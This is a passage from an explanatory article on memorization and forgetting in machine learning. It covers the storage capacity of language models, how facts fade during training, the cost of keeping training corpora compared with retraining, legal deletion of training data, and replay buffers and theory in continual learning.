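Storing text exactly takes far more space, even for a model that predicts text well. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to 2.0 / 0.693 ≈ 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, the Llama model could store about 10 billion tokens word for word if it used its weights for nothing else, which is less than 0.1% of the corpus. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on the same text, could hold 180 gigabytes, which is still only about 0.1 bits per token, a thirtieth of what exact storage would need.

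The number of training tokens per weight varies widely between training runs. *Forgetting in Language Models* gives 7 to 20 for runs that get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, and up to 60,000 for small models that developers train much longer because small models are cheaper to run.

| Training run | Tokens per weight | Bits of capacity per token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for the computation spent | 7 to 20 | 0.5 to 0.2 |
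| Hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 38 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | 1,875 | 0.002 |
| Small models trained the longest | 60,000 | 0.00006 |

No run in the table comes close to the 2.9 bits that exact storage would take. The models near the bottom are nearly at capacity and forget the most when training continues.

This limit applies to exact copies, and a model can be very useful without them because a rule takes up little space and covers any number of cases. A plain table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has a million entries of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits. The small model in *Forgetting in Language Models* learned addition and three other tasks with 2 million weights, which can hold about 7 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight, too few to store the table.

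Morris and colleagues saw the same shift in ordinary text. They trained models on different numbers of web passages, after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on few passages memorized them and predicted unseen text poorly. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation is that a model that can't store each passage separately has to use the same weights for what many passages have in common.

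The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models could complete it. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage they had trained on. Models trained on the largest sets were still skilled at predicting text, but they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

Individual passages also became hard to detect as the training set grew. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's loss whether it had been trained on a given passage. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, the test scored 96% when the training set had 19 million passages and 55% when it had 171 million, where guessing scores 50%. But these scores describe the average passage in a corpus without duplicates. Real corpora repeat famous speeches and software licenses thousands of times, and models reproduce some of these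 word for word.

### Repetition, phrasing and clutter

A model does not divide its capacity evenly among facts. In the biography experiments, the same model stored twice as much when each fact appeared 1,000 times as when it appeared 100 times. These repetitions can occur within a single pass over the data. Wikipedia, for example, may mention the capital of the United States 1,000 times but the date of a harbor repair only once.

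The models in those experiments trained only on the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with text that carries little useful knowledge, in a ratio of one useful token to seven others. With 100 appearances per fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per weight to about 0.05. It fell by a factor of 3 with 300 appearances and by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful document, much as a web address identifies a page's source, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The models learned without instruction that documents with the marker were worth storing.

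Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more facts than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. That assumes the model stores 2 bits per weight, which requires clean data and a thousand appearances of every fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate from work published in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorize every fact in the database Wikidata in 100 passes. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, but they differ by more than a hundredfold, which is a good reason not to treat either as a forecast for real training.

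Seeing a fact worded in different ways affects whether a model can use it. Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model rewrite each biography 40 times and trained on each version for 25 passes. The capacity was nearly the same as with 1,000 passes over a single fixed version, so learning 40 wordings didn't take 40 times the space. They also cite their earlier finding that a model that has seen a fact in only one wording may recite the sentence but almost never answer a question about it. A single page about the lighthouse therefore has two disadvantages, because it gives the date only once and in only one wording.

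### How facts fade between appearances

Models forget during training even when the mix of data never changes. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a classifier got a training example wrong after getting it right. The classifier forgot some examples repeatedly and never forgot others.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, tracked how long a model retains traces of particular examples. They added marked examples at a chosen point in training, never showed them again, and kept testing whether they could detect them. For a speech recognition model, they used made-up phrases that appeared 20 times each. They ranked each phrase against other possible phrases by the model's loss and measured in bits how far it stood out. The phrases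 stood out by 14 bits when they stopped appearing and by 5.6 bits after 10,000 more steps, a drop that makes a phrase more than 300 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, they stood out by about 2 bits.

A language model with 110 million weights retained much less. It saw random token sequences in a single batch, with up to 100 copies of each, and these stood out by only about one bit more than chance. That difference disappeared within 10,000 steps. But random tokens are an extreme case, because they have nothing in common with the rest of the corpus.

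Repeated examples faded more slowly. In an image classifier, examples with ten copies were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than examples with one copy after 200. Unusual examples also lasted longer than typical ones. Examples that arrived just before the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth lasted longer too, because the later steps were too small to overwrite them quickly.

These results measure what an observer can detect. In a separate test on a small classifier, Jagielski and colleagues gave the observer the exact training data and the order of the batches. By repeating the training with and without an example and comparing the results, the observer could still tell whether the example had been used, with 97% accuracy, after 95 more passes through the data. The example had permanently changed the weights, but the random effects of later batches hid the change from anyone without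 the training data and batch order.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from saved checkpoints and inserted invented passages into the batches, including one about the government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times, reworded each time, and others only once. After every step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the key phrase in a test sentence.

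The probability jumped each time the passage appeared and then fell until the next time. The share of the gain that remained fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Most of the forgetting happens early, and what remains after the first few hundred steps fades slowly.

Passages with identical wording produced bigger jumps than reworded ones, but the gains also faded faster. The model lost exact recall of the sentence 11% to 30% faster, depending on the stage of pretraining. By the end of the experiment, the improvement was similar for both versions. This is consistent with the finding that more copies last longer, because Jagielski and colleagues compared many copies with few, while Chang and colleagues compared identical copies with the same number of reworded ones.

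If a fact keeps appearing, what matters is how much of each gain survives until the next appearance. As a simplified case, suppose each appearance raises the logarithm of a fact's probability by 1, and a share r of the total remains when the fact next appears. After many appearances, the total approaches

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, the total reaches 10, which multiplies the original probability by about 22,000. With r at 0.1, the total never gets past 1.1, which multiplies the probability by 3. The fact appears in training equally often in both cases, but with r at 0.1 the model almost starts over each time.

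Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold," the longest gap between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact, however long it trains. Its exact value is uncertain because they estimate it by extending their fitted curves to the point where the model retains nothing, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated gap, counted in tokens, became dozens of times shorter. They think more training data helps mostly because more facts then appear often enough to be learned. The models did not get better at absorbing new facts as pretraining went on. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each appearance of a fact than one trained on 170 billion.

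A model can also fail to retain facts that it sees too early in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies and tested them on sentences with new wording. The models quickly learned which answers were common, such as the usual birthplaces, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to connect individual people with their facts. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the models were forming the internal mechanism that looks up a fact from a name, and the researchers conclude that the final model does not retain data it saw before that mechanism was in place.

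Training on some people more often than others shortened the wait, because the model built the machinery on those people, but it slowed learning about everyone else. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. A developer needs a stored corpus to do this, since they can't control the order of data in a live stream.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on entirely new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Palit and colleagues later traced this kind of collapse to a shared shift in the network's internal states. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such damage. Facts that are forgotten during a well-shuffled run fade gradually, because training on other people's biographies keeps the parts of the network they share in use.

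### Why larger models keep rare patterns longer

Huang and colleagues, of whom Lampinen is one, work out in detail the claim in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that larger models do better because they keep rare patterns until the next example arrives. They start from the known relationship between a model's loss and its size:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave A / N^α in place. With α at about 0.46, a model with a tenth of the weights has an A / N^α term almost three times as large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for very long training runs, but if it does, the smaller model can never learn some part of the corpus.

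To find out which part, they analyze a simplified linear network that can hold a fixed number of features, which are directions in the data that help with some task. They prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance within that task. For example, a common task might make up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, with the features of each task having importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on.

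| Feature | Utility |
|---|---|
| Common task, 1st | 0.95 |
| Common task, 2nd | 0.24 |
| Common task, 3rd | 0.11 |
| Common task, 4th | 0.059 |
| Rare task, 1st | 0.050 |
| Common task, 5th | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features uses them for the common task's four most important features and learns nothing about the rare task. With room for five, it also learns the rare task's most important feature. The four-feature network could represent the rare task, and a batch of rare examples pushes it in that direction. But the common examples that follow push it back, because the fourth common feature reduces the average loss more than a rare feature would.

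Huang and colleagues tested whether the gap between appearances of the rare task matters, apart from the total number of examples. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then delivered all the missed examples in one batch, so that every network saw the same number overall. Longer gaps hurt networks of every size, especially narrow ones. A narrow network learned some of the task from each such batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while a wide one kept part of it and built on that.

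They then ran a similar test while pretraining OLMo models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The rare task was to compare two of 100 words by a hidden order. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could succeed on those only by working out the order. As the researchers made the task rarer, the small models stopped learning it first. Larger gaps between appearances also raised the loss on the task when its overall frequency stayed the same. These results fit the gradient measurements from the same models, in which ordinary text disturbed the task far more in the small model than in the large one.

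On this account, memorizing examples is a step towards general understanding when a pattern is rare. A model must retain something of the first few pairs of words to combine them with later pairs and learn an order.

The evidence for this is good up to about 4 billion weights, the largest size tested. Huang and colleagues did not test models trained far beyond the usual length, and they see their account as one of several that can be true together. Larger models can also represent more complicated functions and learn more from each example. Chang and colleagues found evidence that they learn more from each example. The OLMo model with 7 billion weights gained more from each appearance of a new fact than the one with 1 billion, so part of the larger model's advantage comes before any forgetting. Jagielski and colleagues, however, found that size had little effect on how fast image classifiers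 forgot marked examples. This surprised them, and they suggested that even their smallest model may have been large enough to memorize a great deal.

A developer can also help a model retain a rare task between appearances by showing it more examples, which Huang and colleagues point out may be cheaper than building a larger model. For a fact that appears on a single page, the developer would have to repeat or reword that page, and can do so only if they still have a copy.

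## Can developers keep all the data?

Text is cheap to store. A token of English text averages about four characters, or 4 bytes, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens fills about 60 terabytes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in one region at about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, or about $1,200 a month for the whole corpus.

Training on the data costs far more than storing it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour). At the report's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $5.3 million, not counting earlier research and test runs. The same money would store the corpus for about 370 years.

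| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storing 60 TB in one region | $1,200 a month |
| Storing 60 TB across several regions | $1,597 a month |
| Storing 60 TB in the cheapest archive class | about $70 a month, plus about $3,000 for each full reading |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 1 trillion tokens | $360,000 |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on all 14.8 trillion tokens | $5.3 million |

*The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that solid-state and hard drives have both recently doubled in price because AI data centers need so much storage. Even if cloud prices doubled too, DeepSeek's training budget would still cover 185 years of storage.

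Large computing sites also have plenty of storage space. The Swiss supercomputer Alps has 100 petabytes of disk and 5 petabytes of faster flash storage, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). A 60-terabyte corpus would take up about 1% of the flash.

### Computing power runs out first

A developer can't afford to train on the whole corpus again every time new data arrives. At DeepSeek's rate, replaying 1% of the corpus costs about $53,000, enough to store all of it for almost four years.

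Retraining a model from scratch is expensive even for a team that has all its data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model that Swiss universities trained on 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) argues that most experiments on forgetting impose the wrong limit. They restrict access to old data and allow unlimited training, whereas real applications mainly run short of computing power and time. A tight training budget limits how many old examples a network can retrain on, even if all of them are stored.

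A companion study, *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023), used a stream of 39 million photographs, where the task was to predict where each was taken. Storing the photographs cost about $100 at 2017 prices, down from an estimated $350 million in 1987. Training a standard replay method on them cost over $2,000.

They then built a system that keeps something from every photo and does almost no training. A frozen, pretrained network turns each photo into a short list of numbers. The system finds the most similar stored photos, takes a majority vote of their labels, and adds the new photo with its correct label to the store. A search index cuts the number of comparisons from 30 million to a few hundred. On two large datasets, the system beat existing methods by over 20% in accuracy, even though those methods could replay any past photo.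 But the frozen network never learns anything new, a problem the researchers left for later work.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) argues that an agent with unlimited computing power could retain everything and still adapt, but that one with realistic limits may do better to forget data that no longer helps predict the future.

### Where storage does run out

Prabhu and colleagues make an exception for robots and similar machines that work without a connection. Video is the main difficulty. A camera recording at 5 megabits per second, a common rate for high-definition video, fills about 54 gigabytes a day, or 20 terabytes a year. Three robots with one camera each would collect as much data in a year as the whole text corpus contains. A thousand such robots would collect 20 petabytes, which would cost about $400,000 a month to store at the same cloud price.

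A robot can avoid this by storing less about each experience. *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot that learns to grasp objects while in use. For each new experience, its grasp-scoring system stores only a short vector of numbers and a label. The memory grew from 1.20 to 1.35 megabytes over the experiment, but recalling past demonstrations added 0.7 seconds to each planning cycle, roughly doubling planning time. Time therefore became a limit long before storage did. The drawback of keeping only these vectors is that nobody can recover the original images from them if a later model needs them.

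For a service with many users, storing each user's text takes much less space than storing separate weights for each user. Someone who exchanges 10,000 tokens a day with a chatbot produces about 15 megabytes of text a year. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 140 gigabytes. A million personal copies would take 140 petabytes, more than all the storage on Alps, and storing them would cost $2.8 million a month.

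*LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing continual learning methods, warns that storing even one earlier snapshot of a large model can be prohibitively expensive. This is plausible for a phone or a chip's own memory, but storing one such snapshot on a cloud disk costs $2.80 a month.

### Why developers delete data they could afford to keep

Copyright can matter more than cost in deciding what data developers keep. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a 2025 ruling found the training lawful but not the pirated copies.

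The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. By comparison, storing one book for a month costs about a thousandth of a cent. Anthropic must also destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them within 30 days of final judgment, and certify this in writing. The requirement depends on where a file came from. Anthropic may keep its scanned copies, so it could have to destroy a downloaded copy of a book while keeping a scanned copy of the same book.

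*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) covers 482,460 works. The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past downloading and training, but kept claims over what its models produce and anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward. The settlement does not license future training on the books.

OpenAI deleted two book datasets without a court order. Filings unsealed in 2024, in a lawsuit by the Authors Guild, showed that the company had trained GPT-3 on the datasets, called books1 and books2. Its lawyers said that it stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because nobody was using them. OpenAI therefore no longer had the full corpus used to train GPT-3.

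Courts can also forbid deletion. The Anthropic settlement exempts files that the company has a legal duty to preserve. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September 2025.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Companies also set their own limits on how long they keep conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. A developer that trains on such conversations can replay the originals only until the time limit expires.

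Website owners can withdraw their pages too. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took the preferences that sites had posted by January 2025 and applied them to copies of the web made in earlier years. They dropped pages that had been open to crawlers when first copied. They also filtered out personal information and fine-tuning data whose licenses were too restrictive. Few developers do all this, but it shows that the usable part of a corpus can shrink after collection even when every file is intact.

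Other pages disappear from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly saves copies of a large part of it, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 of these snapshots. Anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy of the corpus. Datasets made of links are more fragile. LAION-5B, a large image dataset, consists of web addresses and captions, so it loses images when the sites hosting them go offline.

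### Who has the data

Usually only the developer that trained a model from scratch has the full training corpus, except for any data it has deleted or is no longer allowed to use. With the corpus, the developer can retrain the model, replay old documents, or check whether a particular page was included.

People who download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may use, normally do not get its training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that developers of such models often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Apertus and a few other models, such as those from the Allen Institute for AI, are exceptions.

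This affects many projects that adapt models to new languages or subjects. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a Southeast Asian version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 200 billion more tokens, and then on instructions, in about 76,000 GPU-hours. That is little more than 1% of what Apertus took, which explains why adapting a model is attractive. But the developers could not replay Llama's corpus, because Meta had never published it. Such projects can use a public corpus like FineWeb instead, although they can't know how closely its mix matches the original.

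Data from deployed systems is the least likely to be kept. These systems constantly produce new data, including conversations, camera footage and records of completed tasks, but their weights are normally frozen and don't learn from it. The operator may keep the records for a month or for years. If someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the original developer receives none of this data, and the software on the laptop may not save it either. If such a system learned online and then discarded the data, the only remaining trace would be in its weights.

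### What deletion leaves in the weights

If the owner of the lighthouse page asks the developer to remove it, the developer can erase the page from its disks in minutes, but a model already trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. *Continual Learning* (2023), a paper on the field's practical uses, notes for both privacy and copyright that others may be able to recover deleted data from the model, and that retraining from scratch may be the only workable way to remove it.

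How much developers could recover from a model depends on the document. A model may reproduce a speech word for word if it appeared many times in the training data, yet keep almost no detectable trace of an average page. The traces of a deleted document also fade with further training.

Deleting training data can also destroy evidence of how it influenced a model. Jagielski and colleagues' most sensitive test for a single example's influence requires the exact training data and batch order, so nobody can run it after the developer deletes the data.

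To remove a document's influence exactly, a developer has to train a new model on the rest of the corpus. This costs as much as the original run and is possible only if the developer still has that data. A cheaper option is to delete the document now and leave it out of the next model's training data. That works if the next model starts from random weights, but a model that continues from the old weights keeps what the old model learned from the deleted document.

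Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The destruction clause in the Anthropic settlement covers files and copies but does not mention model weights. In the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirated datasets was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, those models have nothing to unlearn from the pirated files, but the statement does not cover models that Anthropic had not released commercially.

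Developers can also limit in advance what a model can recite. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a modified loss that skips some of the tokens in each passage, so the model is never trained to predict the full text. This strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The model can still learn the facts in a passage, so the method helps more with copyright than with a request to forget a person.

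Data is simplest to delete when it was never used to train the model's weights. In the photo system that Prabhu, Cai and colleagues built, the network stays frozen and each photo has its own entry in the store. Erasing an entry removes that photo's influence on all later predictions, with no retraining.

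## How much of the past must a learner store?

A robot that can't keep all of its video can still keep a small part and train on it again later. Researchers have measured how small that part can be, and two groups of theorists have proved results about how large it must be in the worst case.

### How a replay buffer works

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) describes the standard procedure. The training program reserves a buffer for k examples. Each time a batch of new data arrives, the program draws a second batch from the buffer, takes a gradient step on the two together, selects which new examples to store, and discards the rest. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) separates the storage policy, which determines which examples to keep in the buffer, from the retrieval policy, which determines which of them to draw at each step. The usual retrieval policy draws every stored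 example with equal probability.

Choosing which examples to store is hard because the program doesn't know how long the stream will last. A buffer that keeps only the first 10,000 examples has no recent data, and one that keeps only the latest 10,000 has no old data. Reservoir sampling avoids both problems. The program stores the first k examples, then stores each later example, number n, with probability k/n, replacing a randomly chosen example in the buffer. After n examples, each one seen so far has the same probability, k/n, of being in the buffer.

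The proof takes one arrival at a time. Suppose that after n − 1 examples the buffer holds each of them with probability k/(n − 1). Example n enters with probability k/n, and if it enters, it replaces any particular stored example with probability 1/k. A stored example therefore has a k/n × 1/k = 1/n risk of losing its place. The probability that an earlier example is in the buffer after this step is

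k/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = k/n

which is also the probability for example n itself. When n equals k, the buffer holds everything, so the rule starts out true and stays true.

With k = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, each example has a 1% chance of being in the final buffer. Example 10,001 almost certainly enters, but any of the nearly 990,000 later arrivals could overwrite it. The last example has only a 1% chance of entering, but no later example can replace it. Over the whole stream, the program writes about 56,000 examples into the buffer and overwrites about 46,000 of them.

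The buffer also reproduces any imbalance in the stream. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) points out that reservoir sampling can miss rare kinds of data. In the example above, a kind of data that occurs 100 times in the million gets one place on average and has a 37% chance of getting none.

A developer can instead reserve equal room for each category. According to *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, this helps most when the buffer is tiny, but the network may overfit to the stored examples if they never change. *Uniform Herding* (2026) also gives every category equal room, but selects the examples again as the network's internal representation changes. With 2,000 stored examples, it reached 44.0% accuracy, compared with 28.6% when the selection never changed, and cut forgetting from 56 to 17 percentage points. An older method, iCaRL, reached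 42.3%, so the newer refinements added little accuracy.

### One frame in 180

In 2019, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues tested how much a limited buffer hurts performance in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*. A network learned three tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, cycling through them one at a time over 900 million frames of play. Without replay, its score on a task fell sharply as soon as training switched to another. The researchers then trained it on an equal mix of new and old play. They also stored the network's original outputs with each frame and penalized it for drifting from them when that frame was replayed.

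| How the network trained | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Tasks in turn, buffer of 450 million frames | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Tasks in turn, buffer of 50 million frames | 30.8 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Tasks in turn, buffer of 5 million frames | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

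In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, the agent with the smallest buffer, which held about one frame in 180, scored within 4% of the agent with the largest on every task. The largest buffer was capped at half of all frames to show that replay keeps working after the buffer fills up, according to the paper's appendix.

The setup favored small buffers because each task returned several times, giving the network fresh training on it. The scores were also averaged over the whole run, which partly hides any drop between visits. The smallest buffer still showed some forgetting, which Rolnick and colleagues think may come from overfitting to the few stored frames.

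A large buffer can also slow new learning, because each new task makes up a smaller share of the stored data. The researchers tested this by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. A network trained only on replayed data learned the fourth task less well the later it was inserted. When half of the training data was new, the timing made no difference.

This method got the best score on three of six Atari games when compared with two methods that protect important weights and store no old data. Plain training with no protection against forgetting beat it on two of the six, since a network that forgets a game can often relearn it quickly. Rolnick and colleagues warn, as Lin did, that holding on to the past could do harm if the rules of a task changed, which is one reason to doubt that a learner should always preserve it.

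### When computing power is the limit

Researchers have proposed many replacements for simple replay, but few have clearly beaten it. In *GDumb* (2020), Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested a program that stores a small, balanced sample of the stream and does no learning until someone needs predictions. It then trains a new network from scratch on the sample alone. The program did so well against purpose-built methods that it raised doubts about what the standard tests measured. However, it is hardly continual learning, and tests that ignore computing time do not penalize it for starting over each time.

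In a 2023 study, Prabhu and colleagues accounted for computing time by limiting how much a network could train. One test started with 1.2 million stored images and added 60,000 at each of 20 steps. At each step, the network could train on 400 batches of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images. By the fifth step, that was 40% of the stored data.

The simplest baseline drew its batches at random from everything stored, with equal numbers from each category. No other method consistently beat it. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original categories completely. Methods that searched for the most useful examples used half of their budget on the search and finished well behind. Distillation methods, which kept the network close to its earlier outputs, ran a third fewer training steps to make up for their extra computation. They trailed the baseline by only about one percentage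 point on the image categories, but by nine on a dataset of landmark photographs, where their accuracy was 26.4% against 35.7%.

The distillation results suggest that lack of computing power explains much of the gap. On the landmarks, the best distillation method trailed by 11.4 points with 40 batches per step and by 3.9 points with 400. With enough computation it might catch up, so distillation could still be useful for a robot with little storage and plenty of time between tasks.

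Random replay can be improved. Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, also assume that all old data is available. Their method groups the old data by task, regularly tests a few examples from each group for forgetting, and replays more from the groups the model has forgotten most. It drops a new example for every old one it adds, so the number of training examples does not rise. This reduced forgetting by up to 10% without extra training computation.

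When storage is abundant, learning new skills can become harder than keeping old ones. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that models with enough replay become biased toward their earlier tasks. Replay is also slower than plain fine-tuning, taking 2.3 to 2.9 times as long on a sequence of eight language tasks, depending on how much old data the model saw.

### Why online learning scores lower

Forgetting is only part of the reason online learners usually score far below networks trained offline. *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2020) separates the causes using a task of sorting small photographs into 100 categories.

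| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Offline, shuffled data, many passes | 73.8% |
| Shuffled data, one pass | 20.5% |
| Categories in sequence, one pass, buffer of 1,000 images | 10.0% |
| Categories in sequence, one pass, buffer of 500 images | 6.2% |
| Categories in sequence, one pass, no replay | 2.4% |

Most of the drop, from 73.8% to 20.5%, occurred even with shuffled data, because the network hadn't trained enough after a single pass. Ten passes over the shuffled data raised accuracy to 54.6%. The order of the data explains the rest of the drop, from 20.5% to 2.4%, and a buffer of 1,000 images recovered less than half of this second drop.

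The order of the extra training also mattered. When the network with the buffer trained on each group of categories ten times before moving to the next, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 6.6%. Going through the whole sequence ten times instead raised its accuracy to 14.5%, because the network returned to each group.

A buffer of 1,000 images is 2% of this dataset, a larger share than the 0.6% that was almost enough for the three games. But it holds only ten images for each of the 100 categories, while the game network had 5 million frames for three tasks. The number of examples stored per category or task is probably a better guide than the percentage of the stream.

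A fair comparison of online and offline methods has to give both the same resources, as *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2025) does. Offline learners in this paper still receive tasks in sequence rather than training on a complete corpus, but they can hold the whole current task and go through it repeatedly. The paper describes both kinds of learner as having a short-term memory of recent data and a long-term memory of selected past data, and uses λ for the ratio of short-term to long-term memory size. λ is large in offline continual learning, where short-term memory is as large as a task, and tiny in online learning, where it holds one batch.

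Their theory measures how badly the stored data misrepresents everything seen so far. If N is the number of examples seen, N_old the number from before the current task, and M the total storage, then

mismatch = (N_old / N) × λ(N − M) / (N + λ(N − M)) × D

where D is the difference between the old data and the new. Suppose the learner has seen 100,000 examples, of which the last 5,000 belong to a new task, and can store 10,000. If the two memories are equal in size (λ = 1), the new task fills half of the storage though it makes up only 5% of the data, and the mismatch is 0.45 D. With λ = 0.01, almost all the storage is a sample of the whole stream, and the mismatch falls below 0.01 D.

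Experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues held storage, data and computation constant and compared the largest λ with the smallest on three image datasets. With simple replay, the online version scored 44.6% instead of 35.1% on the first dataset, 43.7% instead of 31.2% on the second, and 50.7% instead of 40.1% on the third. Three more elaborate replay methods also gained between 3 and 9 points. Under equal budgets, online learning can match or beat the method it is usually compared with, but it still performs worse than a network that can train on the full corpus many times.

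### Staying inside the overlap

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, ask what a learner needs in order never to forget. They set a pass-or-fail standard for each task, such as an error below some limit. A task's acceptable set contains all the weight settings that meet its standard. From one task to the next, the learner carries its current weights and possibly extra information, such as a replay buffer. It avoids forgetting if its weights always lie in the overlap of the acceptable sets of all tasks so far.

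The model with two weights from earlier shows why this is difficult. Suppose predictions may be off by at most 0.1. For example A, with input (1, 0) and target 1, this allows any weights with w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1. For example B, with input (1, 1) and target 0, it allows any weights whose sum is between −0.1 and 0.1. Each set is a strip across the plane, and the strips overlap in a small region around (1, −1). Training on A and then on B left the model at (0.5, −0.5), inside B's strip but outside A's. To reach the overlap, the learner needs a record of A's strip. The weights it had after A, (1, 0), don't provide one, because a task that required w₂ to be 0 could have led to the same weights.

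At every step, then, the learner has to find a point that lies in both the overlap left by past tasks and the new task's set. This is at least as hard as deciding whether the two sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues show that this decision is NP-hard for certain families of sets, including polytopes (solid regions with flat sides) and surfaces built from flat pieces that meet at corners. NP-hard means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

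One example of the result is a linear model whose prediction errors must stay under a limit, so that each acceptable set is a polytope. This example is weak evidence of hardness, because if the learner has kept every past inequality, finding weights that satisfy all of them is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Hardness is much more plausible for neural networks, whose acceptable sets have more complicated shapes. But a developer who kept the whole corpus would also have to find a point in the overlap of those sets, so the difficulty isn't specific to continual learning. Theory has long predicted that training neural networks is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent works well in practice.

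Knoblauch and colleagues' result about memory has more to do with storage. They group together weight settings that are acceptable for exactly the same possible tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group that is acceptable for all the tasks so far. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a learner that never forgets must have perfect memory. The main condition is that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any group. If the learner has lost track of an acceptable group, that group might be the only one acceptable for the next task, and the learner would have no way to find it.

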